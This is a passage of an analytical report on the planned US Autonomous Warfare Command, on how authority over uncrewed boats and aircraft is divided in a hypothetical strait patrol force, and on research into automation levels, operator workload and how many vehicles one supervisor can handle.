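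Under Hegseth's memorandum, as Ryan summarises it, the command would have its own personnel, budget and power to buy equipment, and separate military careers for its officers and enlisted troops. The Pentagon is to work with Congress on the necessary legislation so that the command exists by 1 October 2027. Hegseth called its powers "service-like", according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology. Such powers are unusual because combatant commands mostly use forces that the services have trained and equipped. The precedent is Special Operations Command, which also trains and equips forces for its own specialty.

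The preparatory work is called Project Agincourt. It falls to an office that Hegseth created in June, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which reports to the deputy defence secretary. MeriTalk lists what the office can direct:

- uncrewed aircraft in the three lightest of the military's five groups, which go up to 1,320 pounds
- uncrewed boats, except the Navy's current medium-sized programme
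- uncrewed submarines, in coordination with the Navy's submarine programme office
- uncrewed ground vehicles
- software for autonomy and swarming
- defences against other people's drones

The office has authority over programmes. It can make a patrol boat meet a common technical standard, but none of its listed powers amounts to operational or tactical control, so it couldn't send the boat on patrol. Most of the money and purchasing will probably stay with the services, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

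The regional commands would keep charge of operations in their areas, with AUTOWARCOM supporting them, but this leaves open who would control the vehicles. Under the usual rule, forces operating in a region come under that region's commander unless the defence secretary decides otherwise, so a squadron of uncrewed boats sent to the Gulf would belong to Central Command for as long as it stayed. AUTOWARCOM could instead keep operational control, as Transportation Command does with its aircraft, while the regional commander set the boats' priorities. Regional control is better for a force like the one in the strait, where the boats work with the same ships every day. AUTOWARCOM control makes more sense for a few very long-range aircraft that several regions share.

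Mark Cancian of CSIS objects that "drone" covers too much, from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million Triton surveillance aircraft, which makes the new command's powers hard to define. He also expects friction because the services have different jobs. His comments appear in the Russian outlet NewsInfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* (2026), which also reports that the largest aircraft programmes have so far stayed with the services. A Pentagon spokesman said that the services keep key roles in building forces, running programmes, readiness and integration. These roles are mostly administrative, and the services could keep all of them while a combatant commander decided where the aircraft flew. The spokesman's statement therefore doesn't support NewsInfo's conclusion that the services keep operational control of their aircraft.

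Cancian's worry about friction looks stronger now than it did in September, because more organisations are being set up. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army is creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under a memo of 1 October. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Special Operations Command has a new task force for autonomous warfare, which is absorbing an older Pentagon drone group, according to *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* (UA.News, 2026). There may be good reasons for each of these, but a regional commander who wants twenty uncrewed boats may have to ask several organisations before finding the one that can provide them.

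Money is a more immediate problem. The plan relies on nearly $55 billion, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, a special type of budget bill, whose passage was in doubt. Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, later said that the $350 billion defence version "is not going to happen", but he thought one of about $100 billion was more likely to pass (*HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*, Defense Daily).

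The Pentagon is going ahead with the command anyway. A memo published on 3 December calls for talks with Congress that month about the command's special powers, and for a plan by early January for naming a commander whom the president can nominate. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in the annual defence bill as doubtful. Congress may not be able to block the command, since the president can establish one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. But without congressional support, it would probably lack the budget and buying powers that distinguish it from an office that coordinates other people's programmes.

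### Do better networks pull authority upward?

A commander who can see live video from every aircraft will be tempted to direct them all. Some officers think she should resist, and others think she may well be the right person to decide.

The case for resisting central control uses the same reasoning as mission command. People on the spot know more than headquarters, and by the time headquarters has caught up, the chance to act has gone.

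Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, reply that technology has weakened the first step of that argument. Facts used to be scarce and local, but sensors and networks now spread them widely. A headquarters may even know more than the unit in contact, for example about radio signals that nobody can see or hear unaided. Understanding why something is happening and what to do about it is still scarce. A battalion commander at the front may have that understanding, and so may a staff officer a thousand miles away. Hill and Niemi propose "flexive command", in which the decision should go to whoever can make the best choice in time for it to matter.

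They list the conditions under which control should move up or down the chain of command. It should move up when political stakes are high, problems are difficult, or learning from mistakes would mean heavy losses. It should move down when decisions must be made fast, communications are poor, many operations are under way at once, or local detail can't be transmitted. They give historical examples of both. A Macedonian phalanx would have fallen apart if men within its ranks had made their own decisions. In Normandy, a soldier had the idea of fitting prongs to a tank to break through hedgerows, his local commander let him try it, and General Omar Bradley then made it standard.

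Hill and Niemi also predict that automation will move control upward. They argue that when a group of machines coordinates itself at machine speed, a local officer has no time to intervene without disrupting it, so the important decisions must come from higher up. This argument seems wrong, or at least incomplete. The speed means that a person has to make the important decisions before the machines start, but a captain can set limits for her own three boats beforehand just as an admiral can.

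A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to judge who understands the situation best, and two captains who want the same aircraft will each sincerely believe they do. If authority moves during an operation according to that judgment, the force may end up with two commanders or none. Hill and Niemi admit that their idea is new and prescribes little, and they report no trials of it. Their lists are still useful to a commander deciding beforehand what to delegate.

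In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, retired US Air Force general Hinote (2024) assumes instead that commanders will often lose contact with subordinates. He proposes that a commander and her staff train planning software through thousands of simulations, then give copies to subordinate units before the fighting starts. A unit that lost contact could then consult the software, which would reflect her wishes in far more detail than a short written order.

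Hinote presents this as a new form of mission command, and it would let subordinates act without waiting. But it might also leave them less freedom than they have now, because a detailed model of what the commander wants can settle questions they would otherwise have decided themselves. Hinote expects the software to go wrong in its first real battle, so he wants people trained to notice and correct it while it runs. He rules out falling back on people alone because that would be too slow. Subordinates would therefore answer for decisions made with a tool they could adjust but not stop using. Hinote himself calls these ideas hypotheses.

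The strait shows why better links don't settle which commander should hold authority. Even with perfect links, the commander could decide only 40 of the 60 events that occur each hour in a surge. If she split all 60 evenly with the three local commanders, each of the four would have 15 decisions an hour, which would take 22.5 minutes. An even split works only if the events are spread across the area. If they all happen around one ship, its captain faces the same overload and needs good links to pass some decisions to the other commanders.

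Networks therefore allow authority to move up or down the chain of command, and workload is often a better reason to move it than rank or knowledge. For the force in the strait, it makes sense to delegate routine decisions permanently to the three local commanders and keep reserved decisions at headquarters. A rule that moved authority only when a surge began would depend on the links just when they were most likely to fail.

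### Who assigns, who takes back and who takes over

The commander of the strait force should hold operational control of all 24 vehicles. The boats move slowly between sites, so they can stay where they are, with the two captains and the island officer holding tactical control of their own boats. Each of the four sites keeps two aircraft for its quiet hours. The remaining eight aircraft form a pool, which is enough to bring one busy site up to eight aircraft and leave two in the pool.

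A duty officer at headquarters assigns the pooled aircraft in the commander's name. Each assignment states who holds the aircraft, for what task, until when, and where it goes afterwards. The site that maintains an aircraft can refuse to launch it only if it isn't fit to fly.

Only headquarters can recall a pooled aircraft before its assignment ends, and the duty officer should first consider how losing the aircraft would affect the current task. The recall takes effect when the current holder acknowledges it, so two people never believe they hold the same aircraft. If the holder is out of contact, he keeps it until the assignment ends. With two-hour assignments, a recall that never gets through delays the aircraft's return by an hour on average. Shorter assignments would reduce that delay but require more orders over links that already fail 30% of the time.

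If the commander of the shared vehicles dies, her deputy takes over everything. Succession is harder to arrange when she is only cut off, because she is still in command and may still be giving orders to the people who can hear her. A deputy who takes over too soon gives the vehicles two commanders, which violates unity of command, but waiting too long leaves nobody in charge of them.

Suppose the deputy is the senior captain, her ship checks its link to headquarters every ten minutes, and each check fails 30% of the time, independently of the others. If she takes over after three failures in a row, she will do so nearly three times a day, usually for no good reason. If she waits for six, she will take over about once every two weeks. Real outages can span several checks, so long runs of failures will be more common than this, and the force should set the number from its own records. Waiting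 an hour for six failures is tolerable here because the local commanders can use their own vehicles in the meantime.

The deputy's powers should also be narrower than the commander's. She must be able to assign pooled aircraft and to order every boat she can reach back to harbour, because a software fault can't be left until the link recovers. She should not change the vehicles' limits or install new software, because the force would then have two sets of rules when contact returned. When contact returns, she reports what she has done and remains in charge until the commander expressly takes over again.

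Jamming could also split the force so that the two ships can reach each other but the island can reach nobody. The senior captain then takes over for the ships only. The island officer keeps his two boats and his own two aircraft. He also keeps any pooled aircraft already assigned to him until their time runs out. Nobody else can order his boats home until a link returns, so his orders must state in advance when he should send them back.

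## Dividing each task between people and machines

A captain who receives a pooled aircraft for two hours still has to decide how much of the patrol to leave to its software. It wouldn't help her to know how autonomous the aircraft is overall, though people often ask this. Suppose one aircraft can fly itself anywhere in the strait but sends back plain video, so an analyst has to find and identify every ship. Another identifies every ship it sees, but a pilot on the island has to steer it. There is no sensible way to rank the two by autonomy, because they need people for different tasks and will go wrong in different ways.

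It is more useful to split the patrol into functions, pieces of work that each produce a result somebody can check. A function is small enough when one person or machine could do all of it and a mistake in any part of it would do about the same harm. "Deal with silent ships" is too big because it covers both taking a closer look at a ship, which risks little, and passing the ship's name to the coastguard, which could lead to an innocent ship being boarded.

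Engineers once hoped to assign each function by comparing how well people and machines perform it. In 1951 a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers were supposed to back such comparisons with data on human performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, observe that most of that data still doesn't exist. The comparisons also go out of date whenever the software improves.

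### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT drew up a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on underwater vehicles that people direct from a distance. Here is the scale in its usual later form, applied to an aircraft that has found a tanker which no longer broadcasts its position:

1. The software offers no help, and the person decides and steers.
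2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one, such as a closer look from the north.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, and then turns the aircraft.
7. It turns the aircraft, and then tells the person.
8. It turns the aircraft, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It turns the aircraft, and tells the person only if its own rules call for that.
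10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

When a link fails, an aircraft at level 5 doesn't turn because it receives no approval, but one at level 6 turns because it receives no objection. The exception is a level 6 aircraft that someone has programmed to check that the link is working. Links in the strait are down 30% of the time, so the step from level 5 to level 6 matters more there than most other steps on the scale.

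The scale covers a single decision and leaves out how the aircraft found the tanker. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The aircraft might sweep the sea with its radar unaided, then match the tanker's outline against a register and offer three possible names. A person would decide whether to take a closer look, and the aircraft would then fly the turn by itself. Its level of automation is high for gathering and acting, lower for analysis, and lowest for choosing.

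Even so, levels work badly as a ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report to the US aviation regulator about airlines that had based their policies on a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several dropped the hierarchy because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off separately, and the combinations don't fall into any order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Levels are still handy for describing who does what within one function, as long as nobody adds them up into a score for the whole aircraft.

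### Fixed levels and adjustable ones

In the simplest arrangement, engineers fix each function's level of automation when they design the system, or the commander fixes it in her orders. Everybody can learn a fixed division and rely on it. But the same division has to serve both a calm hour with 12 events and a surge with 60, and it will probably suit one of them badly. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses in efficiency and safety to levels that designers set once and never vary.

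Under adjustable autonomy, either a person or the software can change how much the machine does without approval, depending on workload or risk. In the strait, aircraft might ask the commander before every closer look in calm periods. The commander can decide at most 40 events an hour, so above that rate the aircraft would turn to look without asking and report afterwards.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes adjusting autonomy according to mission and risk. People would be more deeply involved when the risk is high, and machines would have more freedom, with safeguards, when time is short. These rules conflict when a decision is both risky and urgent, as when a warship needs to know within two minutes whether a contact is a tanker. Risk should take priority in such cases, because a wrong identification is just as harmful when it is made quickly. The paper's proposed safeguard,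 a compulsory human checkpoint above a set level of escalation, also puts risk first.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, go further and put the adjustment into equations. Their model combines adjustable autonomy with layered oversight, feedback in both directions, and joint decisions to which each side attaches a level of confidence. The person and the software learn from each other as they work. What the model calls the software's authority is really delegation, and it changes at this rate:

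*change in delegation = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty*

Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour of planning in which a team weighed expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. Delegation therefore starts out growing, at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18. Uncertainty would have to exceed 1.07 to reverse that, and the scale seems to stop at 1, so by this equation uncertainty alone can't reduce delegation until trust or shared awareness has fallen. The simulation broadly followed this pattern, with delegation rising cautiously for the first half-hour and then falling abruptly when trust collapsed.

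The simulation involved no people, so it can't show how a real team would cope with getting so much work back at once. The model also reduces the software's share of the work and slows the flow of new tasks when the person's mental workload passes a safety threshold. A planning team may be able to slow its tasks, but the commander in the strait can't slow the ships, so this rule would give an already overloaded commander more decisions to make.

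The main objection to changing levels is that people lose track of who is doing what. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for directing drone fleets, ranks changes of control among the most demanding moments in supervising machines. Someone who has not been closely involved may be slow to step in. People also make mode errors, expecting a machine to behave one way when it is set to behave another.

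Dispersal makes mode errors more likely. If headquarters tells all 24 aircraft to stop asking for approval, about seven will miss the message because their links are down. A supervisor who knows about the change will expect those seven to investigate silent ships without approval, but they will circle and wait for permission. When the surge ends and headquarters reverses the order, some aircraft will miss that message and keep investigating ships without approval while their supervisors believe they are waiting.

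The force can avoid most of this by changing levels only between assignments. The order that assigns a pooled aircraft could include one more line listing the decisions the aircraft makes by itself. When a surge begins, an aircraft would stay at its old level for another hour on average, but that seems better than a change that reaches only part of the force.

### Designing for interdependence

People and machines often can't work separately, which is a problem for methods that assign each function to one or the other. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson and colleagues instead ask, for each function, who could do it alone, who could do it but not reliably, and who could help. Then they ask what each side must be able to see of the other's work, what it must be able to predict, and how it can direct or influence the other.

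Identifying the silent tanker, for example, requires both the software and the supervisor. The software has measured the hull and found two tankers of that length. The supervisor suspects that the crew has painted over the name, and seeing the stern would settle the question.

- The supervisor needs to see both candidate names and the measurement behind them, since a single answer would hide the doubt. The software needs to register whether he is at his screen and which ship he cares about most.
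- He needs to predict where the aircraft will go next and how long it can stay. The software needs an estimate of when he will answer, so that the aircraft doesn't leave too early.
- He needs a way to ask for a pass behind the stern without taking over the steering. The software needs a way to ask him for a decision.

A chart that assigned the job of identification to the person would have left out all of this, and he might have had to guess from a picture of the bow.

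The evidence for coactive design is thin. Johnson's team used it in a 2013 competition for simulated disaster robots and beat more than twenty other teams, but a single win doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The method also takes time, because someone has to work through every function from both the human's and the machine's side, and most of the coordination it requires depends on a communications link. It is best reserved for the few functions that people and machines share.

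### What happens to people when machines do more

Commanders have an obvious reason to give software as much work as it can handle, but much of the research on automation concerns the drawbacks of doing so. More automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

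Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the software worked at a higher level or took on a later stage. The averages below are rank correlations, where +1 would mean that the measure always rose with more automation and −1 that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments reporting it | Average correlation with more automation |
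|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in two experiments more automation made people feel busier. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. The method used only rankings, so it shows how consistently the results pointed one way, but designers can't use it to estimate how many seconds would be lost to a failure.

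The damage seemed to be worst when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of software, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The usual explanation is that people keep track of what is going on when they choose actions themselves, and stop when the software chooses for them. This is plausible, and a popular design rule, but the −0.90 rests on only two experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a failure.

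Jamieson and Skraaning object that 14 of the 18 experiments tested students. Of the other four, one found that automation improved routine performance, two found no effect on it, and one, which tested Air Force personnel who were new to the task, found that automation made it worse. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect there either. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and concluded that the results did not support it.

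Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. It varied how much a computerised system helped the crews to follow procedures, but the fault was in a valve in the simulated plant. The help kept working, which may well make a broken valve easier to handle. They also noted that the number of crews was small and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. The point about the valve is a good one, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect applies in real workplaces is an open question.

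Newer tests mostly support the effect, but they too were done in the laboratory. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people spot aircraft on conflicting courses in an air traffic control simulation. When the software missed a conflict, people with less automation resolved it faster than people with more.

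Another 2025 simulation of air traffic control, with 192 participants, combined software that highlighted possible conflicts with software that resolved them. When only the resolving software failed, people who had the highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without them. But when both failed at once, people with the highlights missed the conflict more often, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlights to show them where to look. A simple aid is therefore a good backup for a more advanced one only if the two are unlikely to fail together.

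It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the newest software. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argues that researchers established such effects with trained operators on narrow tasks, and that nobody knows whether generative AI weakens or strengthens them. Many participants in the 18 experiments were students, so even "trained" overstates their preparation. For a force like the one in the strait, the lumberjack effect is a likely risk to check for in its own trials.

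### One pilot, one aircraft and broad instructions

In October 2026 the US Air Force announced a flight that divided work in roughly the way these stages suggest. An F-22 fighter pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril. Citing the Air Force's statement, D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot sent high-level instructions instead of steering. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the software worked out how to carry out those instructions, and flew the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time.

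Airforce Technology notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated tasks the aircraft performed, or any details of its software, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the instructions were. "Search the area to the north" leaves far more choices to the software than "turn to heading 040 and climb", although the software does the steering in both cases. The published accounts also do not explain what the aircraft would have done if an instruction had made no sense, or how often the pilot had to correct it.

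The demonstration was still a step forward. Crewed fighters had flown alongside the Air Force's new uncrewed jets that summer but had not controlled them. An F-22 pilot had used a tablet to direct another uncrewed jet, an MQ-20 Avenger, over a Nevada test range on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). But the MQ-20 was a stand-in for the aircraft the Air Force wanted to buy, whereas the YFQ-44A is one of them.

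Broad instructions are especially useful for the F-22. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that the fighter strictly limits its radio emissions to stay hard to detect, which has made it difficult to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. A pilot who can send an uncrewed aircraft one short instruction and then stay silent is harder to detect than one who steers it continuously.

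Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot had "airborne tactical command and in-flight control". That wording again blurs the distinction between command and control. The flight showed that a pilot could direct the aircraft by radio, but it didn't establish who would hold tactical control of it in an operation.

### One patrol in the strait

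Suppose a captain receives a pooled aircraft for a two-hour patrol along the northern shipping lane. The software has to handle some functions because a person would be too slow. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work and operations, points out that a person giving inputs one after another can't keep choosing routes, resolving collisions and recovering lost radio links for every aircraft in an uncrewed team before the situation changes. Other functions have to stay with people because mistakes in them are hard to undo. The table divides the patrol into six functions.

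| Function | Stage | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the search area, priorities and limits | Choosing | The captain, before launch | It depends on the purpose of the patrol, and there is time to think |
| Fly the route and avoid other aircraft | Acting | Software | A collision can't wait for a person or a working link |
| Find ships and compare them with their broadcasts | Gathering and analysing | Software | There are too many ships to check by hand, and a later pass can catch a miss |
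| Turn for a closer look at a silent ship | Choosing and acting | Software, while a supervisor can call the aircraft back | The worst likely result is wasted fuel |
| Identify the ship | Analysing | Software proposes names and a supervisor confirms one | Each can catch errors that the other misses |
| Pass the identity to the coastguard or a warship | Choosing and acting | A person with authority to release it | Others may act on it, and nobody can easily take it back |

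The fourth row is the hardest to defend because software both chooses and acts, the arrangement in which the meta-analysis found the most trouble. Software could instead recommend each closer look and wait for a person to approve it.

If recommendations cut each decision from 90 seconds to 30 across the whole force, the commander would need 30 minutes an hour to handle all 60 events in a surge. That is manageable, and she would stay aware of events. But 18 of those events would occur while a link was down, with nobody to approve a response. If software instead handled the routine events and people kept a quarter of them, 15 would need a person. Those would take 22.5 minutes at the old pace, and only four or five would go unanswered because a link was down. The laboratory evidence favours the first arrangement, in which people choose, but letting software handle routine events is still better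 for a force with links this poor.

The weakness of this arrangement is that if the software fails in a surge, all 60 events return to the commander. Her work rises from 22.5 minutes an hour to 90, at the time she knows least about what the aircraft have been doing. Splitting the events equally with the three local commanders would cut this to 22.5 minutes each, provided the links allowed it and all four were in practice.

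The force can keep people in practice by setting the fourth row to ask for approval on some calm-period patrols, when the commander has enough time to decide. The assignment order would state the setting before launch, and nobody would change it in flight. It would also help to mark silent ships on the supervisor's map with separate software, fed by a shore radar, so that a fault in the aircraft doesn't remove the marks as well.

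## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The patrol along the northern lane works only if a supervisor is free to confirm a ship's name or call the aircraft back, and that depends on how many other vehicles he is watching. Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle at once the fan-out. Makers of drone software quote fan-outs above 100, while a large military drone still needs two people to fly it. Part of the gap exists because the makers don't count most of the people involved.

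### Neglect, interaction and waiting

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), how long it can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to restore its performance. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to calculate how many other robots a person could supervise while the first runs unattended.

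Suppose an aircraft in the strait can search for 120 seconds before somebody has to check its picture or adjust its route, which takes 20 seconds. (These are routine checks, separate from the events that go to the commander.) Once a supervisor has dealt with one aircraft, he has 120 seconds before it needs him again. In that time he can deal with six others, which makes seven:

*fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7*

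If one person can supervise at most seven vehicles, 24 vehicles need four supervisors, because three could watch only 21. But a supervisor with seven vehicles would be busy every second of the shift and always have to turn to the right one at the right moment.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore added waiting time (WT). A vehicle that needs help may wait because its supervisor is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed the problem.

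*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

With 20 seconds of waiting, one person can supervise four vehicles in the strait (120 / 40 + 1), so the force needs six supervisors.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions, with one of four versions of scheduling software. Waiting reduced the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the version, so the drop from seven to four in the strait (43%) is near the low end of that range. Waiting reduced fan-out by 36% even with the most automated version, which acted by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

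Most of the waiting time (63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones) occurred because people hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. One version of the software warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that already had problems.

Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also say that their formula gives an upper limit and doesn't predict how many vehicles a person will actually manage.

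Newer work suggests that the real number is often lower. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage by itself with how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number of robots a person could supervise. In the strait, a supervisor who doubts his aircraft might check each one every minute, although it could search alone for two minutes. That cuts his fan-out from four to two, and better software won't help until he trusts it enough to check less often.

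### How firm is the 70% ceiling?

People also work worse when they are busy nearly all the time. Cummings and Mitchell put the limit at 70% of a person's time and cite three studies, one of which Cummings co-wrote. If the force applies that limit, the four vehicles per person above become 2.8, so each person supervises two vehicles and the force needs 12 supervisors.

| What the calculation allows for | Vehicles per supervisor | Supervisors for 24 vehicles |
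|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 7 | 4 |
| 20 seconds of waiting | 4 | 6 |
| 20 seconds of waiting, and a 70% ceiling on top | 2 | 12 |

The last row is stricter than the research requires. Cummings and Mitchell define busy time as time when a person is actively perceiving, thinking or acting, which excludes the time a vehicle spends waiting. Four vehicles need 80 seconds of attention in every 160-second cycle, so their supervisor is busy half the time, well below the ceiling. Applying the ceiling to the seven vehicles in the first row instead gives 4.9, or four vehicles per person, the same as the waiting formula. The ceiling and the waiting time both allow for the fact that nobody can work without gaps, so using both partly counts the same problem twice.

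Waits grow steadily as a supervisor takes on more aircraft, with no sharp change at the 70% ceiling. In a standard queueing calculation that uses the same average times but lets them vary at random, a supervisor with five aircraft is busy 64% of the time, and an aircraft that needs him waits 16 seconds on average. With six aircraft, he is busy 74% of the time and the average wait is 23 seconds. With seven, the figures are 81% and 32 seconds.

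Cummings and Mitchell call busy time a gross measure because it lumps different kinds of work together. An hour of comparing blurred pictures of tankers is surely more tiring than an hour of checking fuel. A force should treat 70% busy time as a sign that a supervisor may have too much to do, and then check how well he is working.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that vehicles take turns needing the supervisor's attention. In the queueing calculation they don't, and a supervisor with seven aircraft is idle 19% of the time even though aircraft wait an average of 32 seconds for attention. With four aircraft the average wait is 11 seconds, so waiting time depends on the number of aircraft and can't be entered in the formula as a fixed value.

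Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that aircraft get into difficulty independently. If seven aircraft fly into the same squall, they all need attention at once, and the last one waits two minutes.

An operator's work grows in proportion to the number of vehicles when they act independently, but it can grow faster when they work closely together. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) borrows the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight, because what one robot does affects what the other needs to do next. Two aircraft photographing a tanker from opposite sides present the same problem.

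A supervisor can also give one order to a whole group, so that the work hardly grows with the number of vehicles. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user draws on a touchscreen where the vehicles should gather, and they spread out to match the drawing. Drawing the shape takes as long for 10 vehicles as for 100. The fan-out formula isn't useful for such an order because it counts the time each vehicle needs separately.

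But individual vehicles still break down, get stuck or lose their way. Suppose each one needs three minutes of a person's attention every two hours. A group of 24 would need 36 minutes of attention an hour, which one person could just about manage. A group of 100 would need 150 minutes an hour. So a supervisor can direct 100 vehicles with one order only if the vehicles solve nearly all their own problems or somebody else does.

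### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence on large groups comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its goal was for infantry units to use swarms of 250 drones or more in cities, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a swarm of small aircraft and ground robots, and the teams tested them in six field exercises. The last took place at the Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021.

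Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They belonged to the Raytheon team and studied its two commanders, who took turns supervising the swarm. Both commanders had been developing the system since 2017 and used its controls for several hours a week, so they were exceptionally well prepared.

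A commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town and the vehicles in three dimensions. The commander started parts of a plan that the team had prepared, or ordered a "tactic" such as looking at a building from all sides. Software then chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes. Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback who chooses a play and adjusts it slightly, according to Oregon State University, where she works.

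The figure of 100 vehicles includes simulated ones. On the main days of the study, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and added at least 30 simulated ones. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The count reached 103 only after the team added simulated vehicles, which couldn't get stuck in a crowd as the real ones did. The biggest shift had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, but both commanders worked it together and sent out 110 between them.

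Shifts lasted between 1 and 3.5 hours. Adams and colleagues measured workload by fitting the commanders with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) reached that level, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours.

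This result is encouraging, though the measurement has large gaps. Visual work was a large part of the job, but the commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the score for it came from a model of a laboratory task with a single aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and bad weather moved 4 of the 12 measured shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. Stress also seems to have inflated the score for physical work, because it raises heart rate and quickens breathing as exertion does. It had little apparent effect on the score for mental work.

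Some periods were much harder than the average suggests. While the visitors were watching, 16% of the scores were in the overload range. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. Supervising 30 vehicles while the system was failing was evidently harder than supervising 90 when it worked.

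The commanders' comments afterwards support this. One felt "red lined" when he could no longer trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. He also recalled "flying blind" during a period when the positions on his display were at least half a minute out of date. He found working as a pair easier, but the other commander thought it had added to the load because each had to tell the other what he was doing.

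Supervision would be harder still in a force that identifies ships. The robots at Fort Campbell recognised printed tags that stood for people and objects, and the commanders didn't have to interpret live video. Adams and colleagues expect workload to rise if vehicles make more mistakes about what they see or if commanders have to watch video feeds. In the strait, supervisors spend much of their time on doubtful pictures of ships.

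### The people behind the one operator

The commander at Fort Campbell had help. Safety spotters stood in the field, and other people changed the aircraft's batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Someone walked through the launch area with a device that reactivated aircraft put out of action during the exercise. A colleague ran the software that passed orders to the vehicles, and the team leader told the commander which tasks came next.

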